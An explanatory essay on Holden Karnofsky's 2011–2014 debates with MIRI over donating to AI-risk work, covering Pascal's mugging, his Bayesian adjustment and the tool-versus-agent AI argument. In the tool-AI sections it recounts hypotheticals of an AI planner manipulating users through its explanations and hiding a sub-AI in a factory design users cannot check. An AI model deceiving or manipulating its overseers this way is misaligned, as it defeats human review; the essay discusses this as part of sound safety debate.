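# Holden Karnofsky's 2013–14 conversations with MIRI on philanthropy and his later change of mind about AI risk

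## Who was talking, and when did the conversations take place?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2011 and 2014 he held conversations, some by e-mail and some recorded, with people from or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit whose staff study how to make very powerful artificial intelligence safe. Much of the argument was about whether someone who wants to do the most good with a donation should support work on the distant future, and MIRI in particular, or a charity with measured results, such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI and declined to recommend it. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the risks from AI.

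### GiveWell and MIRI

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time project. They had in mind donors like themselves, whom Open Philanthropy's *About Us* describes as interested in giving, short of time for research and looking for charities with strong evidence behind them. GiveWell therefore looked for giving opportunities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable", meaning that good evidence showed the programme worked, it did a lot of good per dollar, and it could use more money well. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (2013), put the 2012 donations that followed GiveWell's recommendations at about $9.6 million.

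Theoretical research on a technology that does not yet exist fits badly into that scheme, and Karnofsky said so when a reader raised the point in 2010. Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, promised about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and at least $1 million from donors, to a new arm that could consider such causes because it was open to any opportunity in any sector. By 2013 its staff were asking whether a cause was important, tractable and not already crowded with funders. GiveWell renamed this arm the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, and it became a separate organisation in 2017.

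MIRI had the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence during the first years of this story. Its aim was "Friendly AI", a term of its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky for a powerful AI whose goals fit what humans want. An unfriendly AI in this sense need not be hostile. Yudkowsky's example at a 2013 meeting was a system that optimises for the number of smiling faces instead of for human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. (Two of the others present found that kind of failure implausible, as MIRI noted in its summary.)

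Yudkowsky supplied most of the ideas. He had also written the Sequences, a large collection of online essays on rationality. Many of MIRI's supporters had discovered the institute through them. Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director by the time Karnofsky published the 2012 critique, and he did much of the work of explaining MIRI to outsiders. Karnofsky spoke as one of GiveWell's two chief executives. He had a professional interest in comparing causes and no technical background in AI.

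### Contacts from 2007 to 2011

Karnofsky met the people around MIRI in the year he started GiveWell. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, names Michael Vassar, later MIRI's president, and Carl Shulman, later one of its researchers. They pointed him to the argument that the best way to do good is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By his later account, he enjoyed the subject and accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and would not automatically share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, and thought the most important fact about them was that nobody with relevant expertise had endorsed them.

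Karnofsky first publicly outlined his doubts about the institute in a comment under a GiveWell post of March 2010. Then, in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), dated 29 June, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, and that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to attend its annual conference and was open to changing his mind in either direction.

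In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. Karnofsky (2011) published the notes with their corrections. According to the notes, the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its research included how a system can repeatedly rewrite its own source code while keeping one overall goal. Its representatives said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a real project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky told them that he accepted many of their controversial premises but lacked a reason to think they had the right team or approach. He asked for impressive achievements that an outsider could check.

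The institute's side had mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor, who had searched the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and found none. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and continued by e-mail. Dario Amodei, a friend of Karnofsky's with a scientific background, joined the call. Tallinn put the chance of death from an AI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky extended the comparison, saying that someone who knows nothing about bombs may be no help to the bomb squad and should spend the effort elsewhere.

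The e-mails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released contain an early form of an argument that became central to the 2012 critique. Karnofsky imagined an AI that works like Google Maps. The user states a goal, the program displays a route, and nothing happens until the user acts. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps querying it for the best next step and then carries out that step. Karnofsky thought people would have little reason to do that, and worried more about a human using the AI to take over the world.

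The LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes Karnofsky's conclusion that he and Tallinn disagreed about how to quantify uncertainty, how to act on low probabilities and how people would use an AI, and much less about computer science. This is debatable, because whether a powerful predictor can remain only a predictor looks like a technical question, but the later conversations support his first two points.

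### The published conversations

Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had their conversation on philanthropy in early 2014. It is easy to misdate because MIRI's staff had several other conversations with Karnofsky in 2013, each with either different speakers or a different subject.

- 19 August 2013: a phone call about "flow-through effects", the indirect and long-run consequences of doing good now. The speakers were Karnofsky, Shulman, Nick Beckstead, Paul Christiano and Robert Wiblin. The blogger jefftk (2013), in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, transcribed it. According to MIRI, everyone agreed that more research on the question would be valuable, but there was a risk that it would not get far.
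- 25 August 2013: Muehlhauser's written interview with Karnofsky about how GiveWell makes its research easy to check. MIRI comes up only in passing.
- 27 October 2013: a meeting on MIRI's strategy between Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Amodei (by then a postdoc in biophysics at Stanford) and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. The transcript, published by MIRI (2014) in January, opens with Karnofsky's reason for calling it: he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.
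- 16 January 2014: a meeting on existential risk between Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. In the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Muehlhauser says that his last guess at Karnofsky's views on the subject was wrong and that he wants to stop being confused about them.
- Early 2014: the e-mail conversation between the same three men, which MIRI published on 21 February. Muehlhauser announced it as a discussion of "future-oriented philanthropy, including MIRI".
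- August 2014: Beckstead, in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*, posted an e-mail follow-up from earlier that year, in which Yudkowsky also took part.

The participants helped write the 2014 texts, but the wording is approximate, so the texts need some care as evidence of who said what. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcripts of both meetings. Steinhardt wrote the first version of the October summary. Yudkowsky felt that it expressed several of his views poorly, and the published text sets Steinhardt's statements beside Yudkowsky's replies. Karnofsky drafted the summary of the January meeting, and the other two edited it, as MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) explains. The e-mail conversation between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) carries a warning that heavy editing may have introduced continuity errors.

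### Astronomical waste

All three men refer constantly to "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 essay by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. If humanity's descendants settle other star systems, far more people could live there than are alive now, and every year of delay in getting there forgoes a huge number of those lives. Even so, Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress.

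Suppose a spacefaring civilisation could last a billion years. Reaching that stage a decade sooner adds ten years, while raising the chance of reaching it at all by one percentage point adds 1% of a billion years in expectation, or 10 million years. For a utilitarian who counts possible future lives like present ones, reducing existential risk therefore comes before almost everything else.

That conclusion may not justify a donation to a particular charity. The essay compares two broad aims, but leaves open whether others already fund the work and whether any given group can change the odds at all. A reader may also doubt that bringing a new person into existence is worth as much as saving someone already alive, and Karnofsky was unsure about that.

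### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny chance of success seems to justify any donation. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) showed how badly this reasoning can go wrong. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is too large for any description to convey its size.

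The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky worried that "almost certainly" is not enough. In one standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. A claim that takes 1,000 bits to state would start with a probability of roughly 1 in 10^301. But 3^^^^3 takes very few symbols to write down, and multiplying it by 1 in 10^301 still leaves an enormous number. An AI that simply maximised expected value would therefore hand over the money. Yudkowsky would not, though he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in which Pascal gives up his wallet for a promised reward that is huge but finite.

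In the charity debate, "Pascal's Mugging" came to mean any appeal to a small chance of an enormous payoff. Karnofsky used it more narrowly. In the comments under his 2010 post, Beckstead pointed out that a voter in a swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. He argued that a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point could likewise be worth paying for. Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not trouble him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. He used "mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and where it stayed above zero only because his brain could not assign a small enough number. MIRI's representatives also rejected arguments of this type, in the 2011 interview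 and again in 2014. But Karnofsky had been arguing mostly with MIRI's supporters, some of whom did not reject them.

### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky tried to give a more formal answer in a GiveWell post of 18 August 2011, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. The post gives the example of choosing between a new restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average rating, which was then 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

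For charities there are no reviews to count, so the post uses probability distributions. A donor begins with a prior, meaning a view of how much good actions of this kind usually do. Then comes an estimate for one particular action, with some margin of error. If both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, Bayes's rule gives an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Amodei worked out the mathematics. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it comes down to

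adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

where X is the estimate and s is the standard deviation of its error. Take an estimate of 10, which is ten standard deviations better than a typical action. If its error is 1, as tight as the prior, the adjusted value is 10/2, or 5. With an error of 3 it falls to 1. With an error of 10, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 20, it is 10/101, or about 0.1, and the estimate has almost no influence.

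Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. If the error is always as large as the claim itself (s = X), the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so bigger threats deserve less attention.

The result depends heavily on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error stays at 10 while the claim rises to 1,000, the adjusted value climbs to 9.9. It is reasonable to think that extreme claims have large errors, but the donor has to add that assumption because the formula does not prove it.

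The choice of a normal prior also matters. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives an action worth 10 or more a probability below 1 in 10^23, which all but rules out such actions before any evidence is considered. If a few opportunities really are thousands of times better than the average, a prior with a longer tail would fit better, and a strong estimate would shrink less. GiveWell noted that the method also works on logarithms, which allows for a more lopsided spread. It is also unclear where the prior should come from. A deworming charity could be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody had those figures. Karnofsky conceded that he trusted his intuitions more than the framework, and that the adjustment could rarely be calculated explicitly.

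Later writers took up both halves of the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses a closely related effect, in which people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when each estimate is unbiased. It also argues against treating all uncertainty as precise probabilities, which would count against formal versions of Karnofsky's remedy. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Russell continues Bostrom's dialogue and asks how much it helps Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

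Karnofsky still stood by the post in early 2014, though he felt that many people had misread it as saying that extraordinarily good outcomes are extraordinarily unlikely. His claim was about the expected value of an action and how much an unreliable estimate of that value should influence a donor. Someone can accept his adjustment in full and still think it quite likely that humanity will settle the galaxy.

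## Why did Karnofsky decline to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012?

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and after launching GiveWell Labs, it could no longer answer that the institute was outside its scope. In May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. The critique explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. Other GiveWell staff shared the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

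The critique concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. As Karnofsky understood MIRI's case, an AGI might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would act to maximise some measure of value, its "utility function", and humans could not stop it. Most possible utility functions would leave out nearly everything people care about, so someone would have to work out beforehand how to write a Friendly one.

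Karnofsky thought this plan would probably end in disaster even if competent people carried it out, that MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, and that the future would probably not resemble MIRI's scenario closely enough for its work to matter. He also had doubts about MIRI as an organisation.

### Two probabilities above 90%

Karnofsky imagined that MIRI had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked without finding anything wrong. He put the chance of a disaster at over 90% if MIRI then switched the machine on.

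He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who drew a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought an AGI could fail in more ways than that. The programmers might translate their values into mathematics correctly and only later learn that those values were disastrous. The AGI might also learn about the world in a flawed way, with the flaw showing up only after it had changed its surroundings. His main intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

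Yudkowsky replied in June 2012. He agreed that the problem was hard, but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what a hundred careful people would all miss, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He added that MIRI expected a proof to show that the AI's goals stayed stable while it rewrote its own code, not to guarantee safety. He said most of the difficulty lay in choosing the right thing to prove.

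Even if Karnofsky's figure is right, it does not by itself count against MIRI. MIRI believed that an AGI without Friendly goals would almost certainly be catastrophic. If so, a design with a 5% chance of working is a big improvement, and by Bostrom's arithmetic each of those percentage points is enormously valuable. In a separate reply that July, Muehlhauser similarly argued that MIRI had always said Friendliness research could only reduce the risk, so the objection holds only if a safer alternative exists. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet, and that promoting a dangerous one would still be a mistake.

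Karnofsky also gave a probability above 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Specialised programs were already beating humans in a growing number of domains, and they might change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that any theory developed before AGI would be useless. He compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also noticed that programmers seemed to judge the intelligence of Watson, a question-answering program, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If developers test for intelligence and good behaviour together, they may get Friendliness without a separate theory.

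Muehlhauser denied that MIRI's case needed a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds. He said part of a research team's job would be to work out which research later developments would make obsolete. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the scenario was too specific, but it makes the mission much broader. Karnofsky replied that a broad mission requires a more impressive organisation, because donors have fewer definite results to check.

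He gave less weight to some familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near, whether it would be as powerful as MIRI thought, and whether it would attack humans or prefer to trade with them. He wrote that he would have found MIRI's case strong if those had been the only objections.

### The organisation and its money

Karnofsky thought MIRI avoided tests it might fail. It published little for the size of its staff, had set few measurable goals, and seemed to spend most of its time on blog posts and rationality training. It also appeared to believe that its people were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences but did not count them as evidence of this, just as good essays about basketball would not show that their author could play. He also gave weight to MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements. In 2009, someone had stolen $118,803 from MIRI, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year.

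Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money for now, saying that this would probably do more for MIRI's mission than a donation. Anyone set on reducing existential risk could use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts, and put "existential risk" in its name so that organisations could see the money was waiting. He did not want MIRI to have no funding at all, and he considered the cause promising and planned to investigate it. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, calling it Pascal's mugging.

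Karnofsky also explained in the critique what could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that MIRI had officially approved. Ordinary comments were a poor way to persuade him because he might not read them all. More impressive achievements or endorsements could also persuade him. If he came to see MIRI as an outstanding opportunity, he would probably try to raise money for it.

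Muehlhauser had read a draft, and Karnofsky put Muehlhauser's response at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but without a clear written answer from MIRI. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. He was harsher in the comments, where he wrote that before September 2011 MIRI had no strategic plan and at best a very broken donor database, and that many of the remedies came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate when he was an intern in April 2011, but no longer did by May 2012.

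### Calculating without acting

The critique develops the Google Maps comparison that Karnofsky had put to Tallinn. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic before it displays the best. Karnofsky thought that an AGI could handle any question like this, and he described tools and agents as two sets of instructions:

- A tool calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. It then displays A in a form the user can understand, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well.
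- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out A.

Karnofsky argued that in most existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with the result, so they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. A program that only displays results does not act to make P high in the real world, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. It may make ordinary errors, such as misunderstanding a question and ranking the wrong option first. Since software usually works this way, he thought tool AI should be the default picture of AGI. A tool this capable could also help people design a safe agent and test its utility function beforehand, which would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He concluded that MIRI's work would increase the risk of extinction, if it affected it at all, because MIRI was preparing the world to build agents.

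Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from "Oracle AI", which people around MIRI usually described as a dangerous agent that humans confine and force to answer questions. A tool, as he used the term, has no wishes that would need to be contained.

Karnofsky also tried to answer objections in advance. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought that this process must produce an agent. He said that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others worried that the program would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend collecting more and let its users decide. Still others expected a race in which somebody builds an agent to gain power. He said that a programmer that reckless would also skip the Friendliness theory, because it would slow the project down, and that security measures would therefore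 help more.

### Which steps do the replies touch?

Yudkowsky's strongest point concerns how the program displays its results. A chess computer may recommend a move after searching millions of positions, and printing the whole search would be honest but useless. A superhuman planner might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. Users will then want explanations they can understand, and the programmers must specify what counts as a good one. If they reward the program for making people's beliefs accurate, or for making people satisfied with the result, it will choose its words for their effect on a human mind. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide,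 which eliminates the disease at no cost.

This example seriously challenges the claim that a tool has no reason to manipulate its users. A crude display would not manipulate them but may be impossible to understand, and a clever one needs a goal of its own. The example does not show that every clever display would manipulate people, and Yudkowsky said he was not claiming any particular failure was certain.

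He also questioned whether planning amounts to scoring a list of options, because there are far too many possible actions. Researchers needed decades, and a good deal of new mathematics and computer code, to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A program that does better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs during the "calculate" step, before it displayed anything.

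Yudkowsky's reply to the claim about ordinary software is convincing. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without a person approving each action. Software that offers suggestions is only the part people see. He also listed well-known AI researchers who had not regarded tool AI as the obvious solution, which makes it harder to call MIRI negligent for not discussing it.

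None of this proves that tools are as dangerous as agents. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that never modified itself would avoid one set of problems, and he left open whether it might be the best design. But he concluded that building one safely would take much the same skills that MIRI wanted to assemble. Muehlhauser repeated this and added that if six careful teams build tools, a seventh may still build an agent because agents are more powerful. So even if tools are safe, building them may not be enough.

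In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the idea more precise using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts its next input by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody would know which part of any program represented a person or a chair. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also works differently from the way he thinks, yet its display is easy to follow. Yudkowsky said it would be much harder to extract reasons from the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film. By then they were arguing mostly about whether people could understand what went on inside a powerful AI.

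### The October 2013 meeting

The same question came up at the October 2013 meeting on MIRI's strategy. According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky interrupted a long discussion of human values to say that everyone seemed to be picturing an AI that receives a utility function and then a command to go. He expected many chances to test and learn before anything like that happened. He accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought they should do it later, with better AI to help them, rather than through "pure theory".

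Yudkowsky thought there might be no time for this. In MIRI's summary, he says AI may develop faster than we would like, and an AI useful enough to help with these problems may not be safe. He also questioned how much the tests would show. He argued that a thousand draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from that barrel, but that a superintelligent system would operate under conditions nobody had been able to sample.

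Steinhardt described a more modest machine, which turns an English question into a logical or probabilistic form, consults a large database and gives an answer. He and Amodei found this fairly plausible. Yudkowsky said that an oracle without goals might be possible but would take 50 more years of work than a Friendly AI. He expected AIs to help build their successors and did not see how a system without goals could do so. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers. Amodei was surprised that Yudkowsky objected to a goal-free oracle because it would be hard to build, not because it would be dangerous. Yudkowsky viewed a Google Maps AGI differently because it makes plans, and people would follow its recommendations without understanding them.

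He gave the example of asking the system for a protein factory to cure malaria. The design contains a small AI labeled "malaria cure efficiency enhancer", and people build the factory even though the explanation is too hard to follow. Amodei thought the users could catch this by asking the system to predict what would happen later. Yudkowsky said they might, unless someone had tried to make the system safer by stopping it from looking more than a year ahead.

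Amodei then called transparency the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, easier transparency would be the reason. He thought researchers get an algorithm to work before they try to interpret it, whereas Steinhardt thought they do both together because they have to debug their systems. When Yudkowsky suggested that the old, mysterious kind of neural network had lost out, Steinhardt told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

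The group also disagreed about how people would respond to the problem. Karnofsky thought academics would do good work on Friendly AI if someone could get them to take it up, and he and Amodei expected it to be fairly easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky expected neither.

### Was it ever a knockdown objection?

A few months later, in the e-mail conversation, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that nobody else took his "personal knockdown objection" seriously. Karnofsky and colleagues record his reply that many people took tool AI seriously, though not as a knockdown objection, and that he had never seen it as one either. He saw it as an example of how badly MIRI had formulated the problem. He said the confused replies he got on LessWrong had strengthened his impression that MIRI's supporters were not thinking well about it.

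Karnofsky's 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the argument a bigger role. He recalls that friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He came to regard it as "a very strong candidate" for a good argument against MIRI's work that would also explain why experts did not support it. Open Philanthropy's shorter post calls it "a strong candidate".

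The two accounts are compatible, since a strong candidate can fall short of a proof. The 2012 critique supports Karnofsky's denial that the tool argument was a knockdown objection, because he wrote there that his objections did not make a tight case and that MIRI's arguments were too vague to allow one. He also listed MIRI's failure to answer his objections as a sign of poor competence, which fits what he said in 2014. But calling the tool argument "an example" understates its importance. In 2012 he used it to conclude that MIRI was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development, and according to the 2016 essay, it was also his best guess at what the experts knew and MIRI did not.

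By 2016 Karnofsky had also changed his mind about the substance of his argument about tools and agents. Open Philanthropy attributes part of the change to deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but felt they were unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

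These concessions affect the first step of his argument. A network that has learned to go straight from a situation to an action may contain no readable list of options and scores, so removing the "execute" instruction may not leave a helpful display.

### Tools and agents in 2026

Developers and their customers now routinely run the leading AI models as agents, so tool AI has not remained the default. Karnofsky was partly right that calculation and execution can be separated. A language model that only produces text leaves its user to decide what to do with that text. But developers now attach a program that carries out each suggestion and prompts the model for the next, very similar to Tallinn's "master" program of 2011. Karnofsky was wrong to think that people would have little reason to do this, since it saves them work. His argument that only reckless programmers would build agents,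 and that they would ignore safety research anyway, also looks weak, because companies that sell agents pay for research on making them safe.

Some researchers have continued to argue that people should build AI that does not act. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One of its intended uses is to check the actions of AI agents, which is close to Karnofsky's hope that tools would help make agents safe. People would still need to be able to trust its answers to questions they could not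 check themselves, a problem on which Yudkowsky and Amodei got stuck in 2013.

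## What should a donor do who does not understand the far future?

Few donors could have judged the argument about tool AI for themselves. In the e-mail conversation of early 2014, Karnofsky argued that donors who couldn't judge it had good reason to give elsewhere, whether or not MIRI was right. He was thinking of people like a software or finance professional with two hours a year to decide where to donate.

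### Karnofsky's claim and the dentist

Karnofsky and colleagues record the claim that someone who has studied how to save lives now, but not how to improve the far future, should give to charities that save lives now until they understand the far future better. A donor can accept this while valuing future people equally with present people, as Karnofsky did, and without believing that humanity has only a tiny chance of settling the stars. Karnofsky said he had no clue what that probability was, and he was unhappy endorsing either a small or a high figure.

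Yudkowsky at first argued against a much stronger claim, that AMF might be the best way to improve the far future. He thought it wildly unreasonable to expect that a search for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today would also find the one that does the most good for the galaxy. He thought AMF could not be the best choice, but he did not insist that the best choice was MIRI, or even a charity that had heard of existential risk.

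Karnofsky replied with the example of a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend next week on whatever work would benefit Africa most. Leaving aside the option of earning money to give away, Karnofsky would probably tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry. This advice would not mean that dentistry is the best way to help Africa, only that it is something useful the dentist knows how to do. Yudkowsky called this claim "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true, and asked Karnofsky to be much clearer about the difference.

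The two claims were easy to confuse, partly because Karnofsky had some sympathy for the stronger one. He promised to write a post that Yudkowsky could quote, and in July he argued in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014) that people who took solid opportunities to do good had done more for later generations than people who acted on uncertain theories about the far future. The developers of the steam engine, for example, changed the world without planning to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people have ever tried to plan that far ahead, so there would be few successes even if planning worked well. Yudkowsky had described one possible success in January. The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw nuclear weapons and arranged for Einstein to warn President Roosevelt.

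Karnofsky thought that someone without a technical background could read all of the Sequences, MIRI's summaries and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and still reasonably hold off on giving to MIRI. To be confident in MIRI, that donor should know its staff and their record better than Karnofsky did, or should have asked people who knew about AI for their best criticisms. He compared MIRI's case to a get-rich-quick scheme because it was very exciting to an altruist and benefited the people making it. Most people cannot find the flaw in a clever scheme, but they are right to reject it anyway.

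A donor who does not understand the future can also wait. In a comment on the July post, the economist Robin Hanson called saving money for later use a very robust strategy. Karnofsky answered that he could not set conditions today that would ensure people spent the money well in a hundred years. He also questioned the appeal of compound interest. At a real return of 2%, $1,000 becomes about $1 million in 350 years, but some of that growth only compensates the saver for waiting. The benefits of bednets may compound too, because healthy children grow up to do useful things.

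This is a reasonable answer to a plan to save for centuries, but a donor could also save for five years and see what GiveWell learns. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in 2012, a donor-advised fund. His claim in the e-mails avoids this problem only because he was discussing that year's donation and assumed he would make one.

### Yudkowsky and the Federal Reserve

Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky might be falling into "epistemic despair", and he used a mistake of his own as a warning. In 2009 he had written that economists' best plans, including those of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would probably have no effect or a negative one, because macroeconomics was not good enough to steer an economy. By 2014 he believed that the Fed had prevented another Great Depression and should have done more of the same, earlier and faster. He thought the result would have been terrible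 if the Fed had shared his doubts and given up. He concluded that people with a partly wrong theory may still push in the right direction. Arguments that research on Friendly AI was as likely to do harm as good, or that people could have little effect on existential risk, seemed to him "suspiciously similar" to his earlier argument about economists.

Karnofsky said he was claiming neither of those things, only that he did not know enough about Friendly AI to spend money on it sensibly, and that many of MIRI's fans did not either. He argued that the rational choice depends on the evidence a person has. The Fed should not have given up, because it was the institution best placed to act. But if someone had offered Yudkowsky control of the Fed in 2009, he should have handed it back to Ben Bernanke, its chairman. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification and said that some of Karnofsky's fans had been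 arguing a different version with him.

This answers the charge of despair, but the comparison also supports Yudkowsky's position. When an amateur hands the Fed back to Bernanke, an expert goes on managing the economy. A donor who gives to AMF leaves existential risk to the people already working on it, and Yudkowsky thought there were almost none.

### Was anyone else working on it?

Yudkowsky thought that the planet was on fire for about two reasons, that only a tiny handful of charities were trying to put the fire out, and that AMF was unlikely to do so by accident. He thought it made sense to fund an imperfect organisation if it was the only one attempting the most important job. Karnofsky agreed with the principle but doubted that anyone could easily tell that nobody else was attempting it.

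He had explained why in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013). In an efficient financial market, bargains are rare because other investors have already bought them. Karnofsky thought charity worked a little like this. Many people want to do good, enjoy recognition for it and look for neglected problems, so they tend to take the best opportunities before an outsider finds them.

GiveWell had learned this from a guess of its own. In 2012 it could not find a major foundation working on meta-research, which studies how to make research itself more reliable. When it looked harder, it found several interested funders. It also found that others were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids. The Sloan Foundation, which ran a biosecurity programme for several years, reported that American government funding for biodefence had grown from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion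 in 2010. (Sloan took some credit for this, which GiveWell did not find convincing.)

Karnofsky wrote in the e-mails that he had repeatedly thought of a wonderful idea that nobody seemed to be working on, then discovered capable people working on a smarter version of it under a different name. Even if those people were few and the world was ignoring them, starting a nonprofit around his original idea would have been a mistake. For a long time, he had thought MIRI had made this mistake. By 2014 he thought that any experts MIRI had missed must be extremely hard to find. He guessed that any such experts worked at Google or for the US Defense Department, and added that this would not be a reason for inaction.

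The argument is a good reason to search a field before calling it empty, but it does not show how much work is enough. Brian Tomasik, commenting on the 2013 post, pointed out that a cause with some funding may still need far more. He added that charity has no common unit of "good", so a donor with unusual values should expect to find more gaps. Karnofsky replied that if a donor's unusual values explain why they see a wonderful opportunity that everyone else ignores, the donor should become somewhat less sure of those values. Muehlhauser guessed in *How efficient is the charitable market* that charity was far less efficient than finance.

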